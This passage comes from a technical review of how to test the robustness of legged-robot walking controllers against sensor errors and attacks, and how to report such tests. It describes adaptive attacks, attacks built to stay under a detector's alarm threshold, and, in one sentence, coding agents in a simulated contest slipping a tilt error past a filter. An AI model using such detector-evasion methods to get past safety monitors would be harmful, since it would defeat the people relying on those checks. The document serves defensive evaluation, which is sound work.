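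Other designs let the network decide how to combine the sources. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *MBC*, add the outputs of a blind and a perceptive controller:

action = blind action + perceptive action

During training, a penalty keeps the perceptive part small when the map resembles ordinary terrain, so the blind part mostly controls the robot there. A real Go2 kept walking over complex terrain after its LiDAR was covered with a bag. One possible weakness is that a corrupted map also looks unusual, and the unusual maps in training showed gaps and platforms, where the perceptive part could be large. The controller from Zhang, Klemm and colleagues learns how much to rely on each map point based on that point's uncertainty value.

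Studies of gating and blending have mostly tested different failures. Wang and colleagues found that a gate helps when the image is almost worthless, while *CAP* found that blending helps when it is partly usable. A controller could do both, blending while the image contains usable terrain information and closing the gate when it does not.

### Gaps that the robot never saw

A robot that falls back to walking without vision can do, at best, what a blind controller can. Liu, Cheng and colleagues state that their quadruped cannot cross gaps after its perception fails, and that they aim to keep it walking on stairs and ramps. Wang and colleagues left gaps and platforms out of their tests with damaged images for the same reason.

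Ren and colleagues' recovery step is a partial exception. It works only if there is ground within reach of the longer step, and they say the robot may fail otherwise. The blind controller cannot choose a foothold on the far side, so the foot lands wherever the step ends.

Memory can help if the robot saw a gap before its camera failed, but only until the robot walks past the last ground the camera measured.

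### Slowing down and stopping

A robot can slow down, stop or choose another route instead of continuing blind. A robot that moves at 1 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s² needs 0.5 m to stop, or 1 m if its software takes half a second to detect the bad image.

Stopping is harder for a humanoid. In the simplest model of balance, a walker moving at speed v with its centre of mass at height h comes to rest only if its next foot lands a distance v · √(h/g) ahead of the centre of mass, where g is gravitational acceleration. At 1 m/s with h = 0.7 m, that distance is 27 cm. If there is a hole at that spot, the robot must take another step or it will fall.

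Several groups therefore train a separate stopping controller and a monitor that estimates whether stopping is still possible:

- *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) trains a controller that brings a Unitree G1 to an upright stance from many starting states. It does not consider the surroundings, so it might try to stand on the edge of a stair.
- *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds another option. If the estimate indicates that the robot can no longer stop, the software switches to a controller for falling.
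- *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) switches to a balancing controller when a fall seems unavoidable or when the monitor's estimate is too uncertain. In tests with pushes, this reduced falls, especially for a walking controller that received very noisy readings and suffered sensor blackouts. It caused no false alarms during undisturbed walking.

These monitors check whether the body can still recover, not whether the camera is right. They would classify a robot walking steadily toward an unseen gap as safe until its foot missed the ground. A useful system would need to connect them to an image detector so that the robot slows down while it still has room.

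A navigation program can also change the speed command after the robot touches something unexpected. In *Resilient Legged Local Navigation*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a network to do this for ANYmal by sending commands to Miki and colleagues' walking controller. During training, they hid half of the obstacles and pits from the network's map. When a foot sank into a hidden pit, the network commanded the robot to move away from it until the robot was stable again. With every pit hidden, the simulated robot reached its target in 93 percent of runs, compared with 57 percent for both a conventional planner and a network trained with everything visible. In a test on the real robot, the walking controller could not get out of a pit without the network's new commands.

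The robot still has to touch the hazard first, which works only if the pit is shallow enough to climb out of. *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (2026) tries to prevent this contact by having the route planner penalize uncertain terrain. A larger penalty makes the planned paths more cautious, so they avoid such areas.

Caution can hinder a robot on shiny floors, where much of the map may be uncertain or wrong. Jin and colleagues point out that their network always avoids ground that the map marks as impassable, so a false obstacle can keep the robot from its target. They suggest teaching robots to probe doubtful ground and correct the map. Continuing without vision may be the better choice on a floor known to be level, but stopping is better near a loading dock.

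## Checking a claim that a controller is robust

A developer may call a walking controller robust because it survived an attack, worked with the robot's camera covered, or completed a thousand simulated runs without falling. Each result depends on how the errors were chosen, where the robot walked and how many trials it ran. A buyer or safety engineer judging the claim should first check how strong the attack was, because even a fragile controller can survive a weak one.

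### Was the attack made for the final controller?

The standard for this check comes from security research on image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the tester constructs after the developers have finalised the defence. The tester may use everything known about the defence, and the only restriction is the agreed limits on the errors. Any later change to the defence requires a new attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls tests with non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility".

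Many developers have tried to meet this standard and failed. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues used known techniques to break all thirteen published defences they examined, although nearly all of these came with adaptive tests. A common mistake in those tests was to reuse an attack that had beaten an older defence without changing it to fit the new one. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) applies the same principle, that attacks should be adapted to the defence, to language models.

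For a walking controller, an adaptive test means training a new attacker against the final weights, as Shi and colleagues did with the repaired ANYmal controller. In tests by Zhang and colleagues (2021), a simulated Ant trained with the smoothness penalty scored at least 3,412 under five older attacks, but only 2,511 under a learned attacker. Training against a weak attacker can also make a controller less robust. Hopper controllers trained against a critic-based attack scored 291 in the worst case, compared with 636 for ordinary ones. Fan and colleagues also found that adversarial training protected their controllers inconsistently, while the smoothness penalty reduced safety violations.

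Testers should score each starting position by the worst result across all their attacks. Suppose two attacks each topple the robot from a different half of the starting positions. The robot survives 50 percent of runs under either attack, but an attacker who can choose between them for each starting position topples it every time.

### Attacks that stay below the alarm

A controller with a gate or detector needs a further test, because an attacker who knows of the detector will try not to trigger it. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, give this attacker a precise goal: minimise the controller's reward subject to

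KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) ≤ ε

ρ is the probability distribution of the readings and actions in an ordinary run, and ρ_ν is the same distribution under attack. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how easily an observer could tell the two apart, and it is 0 if they are identical.

An attack can do harm without changing how often each state is reported. Suppose that a machine starts in state A in one third of runs and in state B in the rest. An attacker who always reports the wrong state misleads the controller every time, but also makes A appear twice as often as it should. If the attacker instead reports every A as B and half of the Bs as A, the reports are false in two thirds of runs, but the controller still receives A in one third of runs, so the attack can't be detected from the frequencies of the reported states.

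Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the idea on four simulated tasks, including Hopper and HalfCheetah. They trained a detector on normal runs and set it to raise a false alarm on 3 percent of them. It caught ordinary attacks almost every time but rarely caught attacks trained to avoid detection. Without a detector, the ordinary attacks did more damage than the hidden ones. Ten volunteers who watched videos of the two simplest tasks also spotted the ordinary attacks, but judged the hidden ones about as suspicious as normal runs.

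The gate that Wang and colleagues built for the Go2 closes when its score falls below 0.5. An adaptive attacker would get a reward when the robot falls and a penalty whenever the score drops below that limit. A gradient attack has to use the score itself, because the on-off decision has a slope of zero almost everywhere and so gives no information about how to keep the gate open. An attack that used the decision instead would probably trigger the gate and make the controller look robust. Keeping the gate open might not be difficult, since 24 percent of images with two unfamiliar kinds of damage got past the limit.

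No published study appears to have run this test on a walking robot's vision gate or learned detector, even in simulation. The nearest case is the simulated contest between coding agents, in which a slowly growing tilt error got past a G1's filter. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* rates defences against false perception at 3 to 5 on a nine-level technical readiness scale, compared with 7 to 9 for protected communication links. Only 15 of the survey's roughly 130 sources had peer-reviewed tests specific to quadrupeds.

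### Familiar errors and easy ground

A test with strong corruption can be easier than it sounds. In simulation, Wang and colleagues' robot walked with stronger versions of the three kinds of damage from its training. They used the two unfamiliar kinds only to check how well the gate classified images, so the walking success rates don't cover them. Familiar damage can also be easier for the gate to recognise when it is stronger. A report should list the training and test errors side by side, and the test errors should include at least one kind that is new to the controller.

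An average over different terrains can also hide a weakness. In Wang and colleagues' hardware tests with disturbed images, the robot passed 96 percent of all 180 trials, but 88 percent of the stair climbs and only half of the stair climbs with motion blur.

Ground that a robot can cross without sight is a reasonable place to test a fallback, but success there doesn't show that the controller can use a partly damaged image on harder ground. Running a blind controller on the same course shows whether the robot needs sight to cross it. If the blind controller always succeeds, the test shows only that bad vision did not make the perceptive controller worse.

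The difficulty of the terrain also needs an exact description. In Wang and colleagues' main text, all simulated tests use the middle difficulty level, but in their appendix the robots start on the easiest level and move up as they succeed. A success rate near 100 percent is weaker evidence of robustness if the robots start on the easiest level.

The same table should show performance with and without errors, since a controller may avoid falls by walking slowly. A defence can also do more harm than the attack, as several did in tests by Mohan and colleagues.

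### What the number of trials supports

If a controller's true success rate is p, it succeeds in n independent trials in a row with probability pⁿ. The lowest rate that would still produce such a streak 5 percent of the time is

p_low = 0.05^(1/n)

This is the lower limit at 95 percent one-sided confidence:

| Trials, all successful | Success rate supported |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
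| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% |

If a controller succeeds in all five trials, the two-sided 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate starts at 48 percent, which is lower than the one-sided 95 percent bound. A single failure lowers the bound a lot in a small test, and 19 successes in 20 trials give a one-sided bound of only 78 percent. A controller that fails one time in ten still has a 59 percent chance of passing a five-trial test.

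Small tests are even weaker for comparing controllers. If one controller succeeds in five of five trials and another in three of five, the difference may be due to chance. If the two were equally good, both failures would fall on the second controller 22 percent of the time.

These limits assume that the trials resemble the robot's future work. Twenty walks over the same wet tile under the same lamp give little evidence about other floors. Many trials of one controller also don't show that the training method works reliably, because another training run may produce a weaker controller. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained 21 controllers for each setup and reported the one with median robustness.

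#### A thousand runs without a fall

A test of 1,000 random 20-second trials without a fall supports a success rate of 99.7 percent. At that rate, a robot that walks for eight hours a day, the equivalent of 1,440 trials, could fall about four times a day. To show with 95 percent confidence that a robot falls less than once in 1,000 hours, testers need about 3,000 hours without a fall. That is 540,000 trials of 20 seconds, which is practical only in simulation.

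Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, build this kind of calculation into training. Their program draws random starting states and disturbances, which can include sensor noise, and looks for a violation of a safety rule. If it finds one, it adds that case to the training set, retrains the controller and draws new cases. If it finds none in enough cases, the violation rate is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ. With a fixed number of cases, "enough" means

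n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

or 4,603 cases for a rate of 0.1 percent at 99 percent confidence. They applied the method to a pole on a cart and a quadrotor drone, not to a walking robot.

Repeated testing can make a controller seem more robust than it is. A controller that fails in 1 percent of runs has a 5 percent chance of completing a 299-run test without a failure. Developers who retrain and retest it 14 times without improving it have about an even chance of passing at least once. A report should state how many versions failed before the one that passed.

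This arithmetic does not cover errors chosen by an attacker, as the ANYmal group found in its tests with pushes. Running one learned attacker 1,000 times measures precisely how effective that attacker is, but finding out whether a stronger one exists requires trying different attackers.

### From simulation to a real robot

A fall in simulation is useful because it gives testers a specific attack to try on the hardware, as Shi and colleagues did with ANYmal. Survival in simulation is weaker evidence, because the simulated robot may be stronger than the real one. Wang and colleagues first gave their simulated Go2 the real robot's reported maximum joint torque of 45 Nm. Its jumps transferred badly to the real robot, but transfer improved substantially when they lowered the limit to 30 Nm. A simulated robot with too much torque could also recover from a sensor error that would topple the real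 one.

The safest way to attack a real robot is to add the errors in software, between the state estimator and the network, because the emergency stop still receives the true readings. Testers can start on a flat floor with small errors and increase the whole error budget in stages. They should also mark any trial in which the safety rope pulls tight, because the rope may have prevented a fall.

A robot still needs a safety rope when it walks slowly. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* gives the kinetic energy of a 50 kg robot at 3 m/s as 225 J. At 0.5 m/s it is only about 6 J, but a fall that drops the body 30 cm releases about 150 J at any speed.

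An early stop protects the robot but makes failures harder to count, since some robots that tilt past the limit would have recovered. The simplest rule is to fix the limit in advance and count every stop as a failure. Wang and colleagues used a similar rule in their jumping and climbing trials, where a success meant no fall, no emergency stop and no human help.

Errors added in software bypass the camera, the mapping program and the state estimator, so they don't show whether an attacker could cause the same errors from outside. Testing that also requires physical disturbances such as mirrors, lamps and wet floors.

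### Do formal guarantees exist?

A formal guarantee would cover every error within the budget, including those no attacker found. No published method appears to give such a guarantee for a full-size walking controller when an attacker chooses the sensor errors.

Programs that prove properties of neural networks mathematically offer the most direct way to check a robustness claim. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), many of these programs handle only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks with piecewise-linear activation functions. Those programs could not handle Wang and colleagues' controller, which has an image network, a recurrent memory and an action network with layers of 512, 256 and 128 units and curved activation functions. Even a proof that a false sensor reading changes the joint targets only slightly would not show that the robot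 stays up. Proving that also requires a model of the robot's body and its contacts with the ground.

#### Guarantees from added noise

Smoothing avoids analysing the network. The software adds fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to the readings at every step, and testers measure how well the noisy controller performs over many runs. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) and *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) use this to derive a lower limit on the reward under attack. Applied to falls, the rule says that a noisy controller that stays up with probability p will stay up under attack with probability of at least

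Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and B is the total size of the errors over the run, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares.

Limiting the total error is a problem for walking robots because small errors add up over many steps. A tilt error of 3° that lasts 20 seconds covers 1,000 control steps, so the total B is 3 × √1000, or about 95°. If the robot stays up 99 percent of the time with random noise added, guaranteeing that it stays up even 50 percent of the time under attack requires σ = 95/2.33, or about 41° of tilt noise at every step. No controller could balance with that much noise. For an error that lasts half a second, B is 15° and the noise needed is about 6.4°, not far above the 5.7° that Tan and colleagues' simulated quadruped tolerated on flat ground. A guarantee against very short attacks may therefore be possible, but the robot would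 have to walk with the noise all the time. The newer *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) also uses a limit on the total error over a run.

#### A certified quadruped

Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026), in *ContractionPPO*, come closest on a real legged robot. They train a second network that defines a distance between the robot's motion and the desired motion, and penalise the controller whenever this distance does not shrink at a rate α. If their conditions hold and a disturbance never exceeds d, the robot's error eventually stays below about

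(d / α) · √χ

where χ is the ratio between the largest and smallest scale factors that the distance allows. A real Unitree Go1 held a handstand in winds of up to 9.6 m/s, although it had not trained with strong wind.

The guarantee has three important limits:

- It covers only the states that the robot explored in training.
- It assumes smooth equations of motion, while a foot hitting the ground causes a sudden change.
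- The disturbance acts on the robot's motion, not on its sensor readings.

The third limit may be the easiest to remove. Zinage and colleagues cap how sharply the controller reacts to its readings, so a limited sensor error causes a limited change in torque. They could treat that change as a disturbance, but they did not work this out or test it. Their paper gives an average failure rate of 10 percent in the text and zero in the table, so the success figures need checking.

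### What a usable report states

- Channels: which readings the errors affected, whether they entered in software or through the sensor, and whether linked readings, such as the tilt and the height map, changed together.
- Error budget: the size, rate of change and duration of the errors, with the measurements behind them and the smallest budget that caused a fall.
- Attacker's knowledge: whether the attacker had the controller's weights, could run it or had only recordings, whether it knew of any gate, and whether the testers retrained it against the final version.
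- Terrain: the exact obstacles and surfaces, with a blind controller's result on the same course.
- Number of trials: successes and attempts for each condition separately, the rule for counting a failure, and the number of training runs and rejected versions.
- Clean performance: success rate, speed and falls without any errors, with the defence switched on and off.
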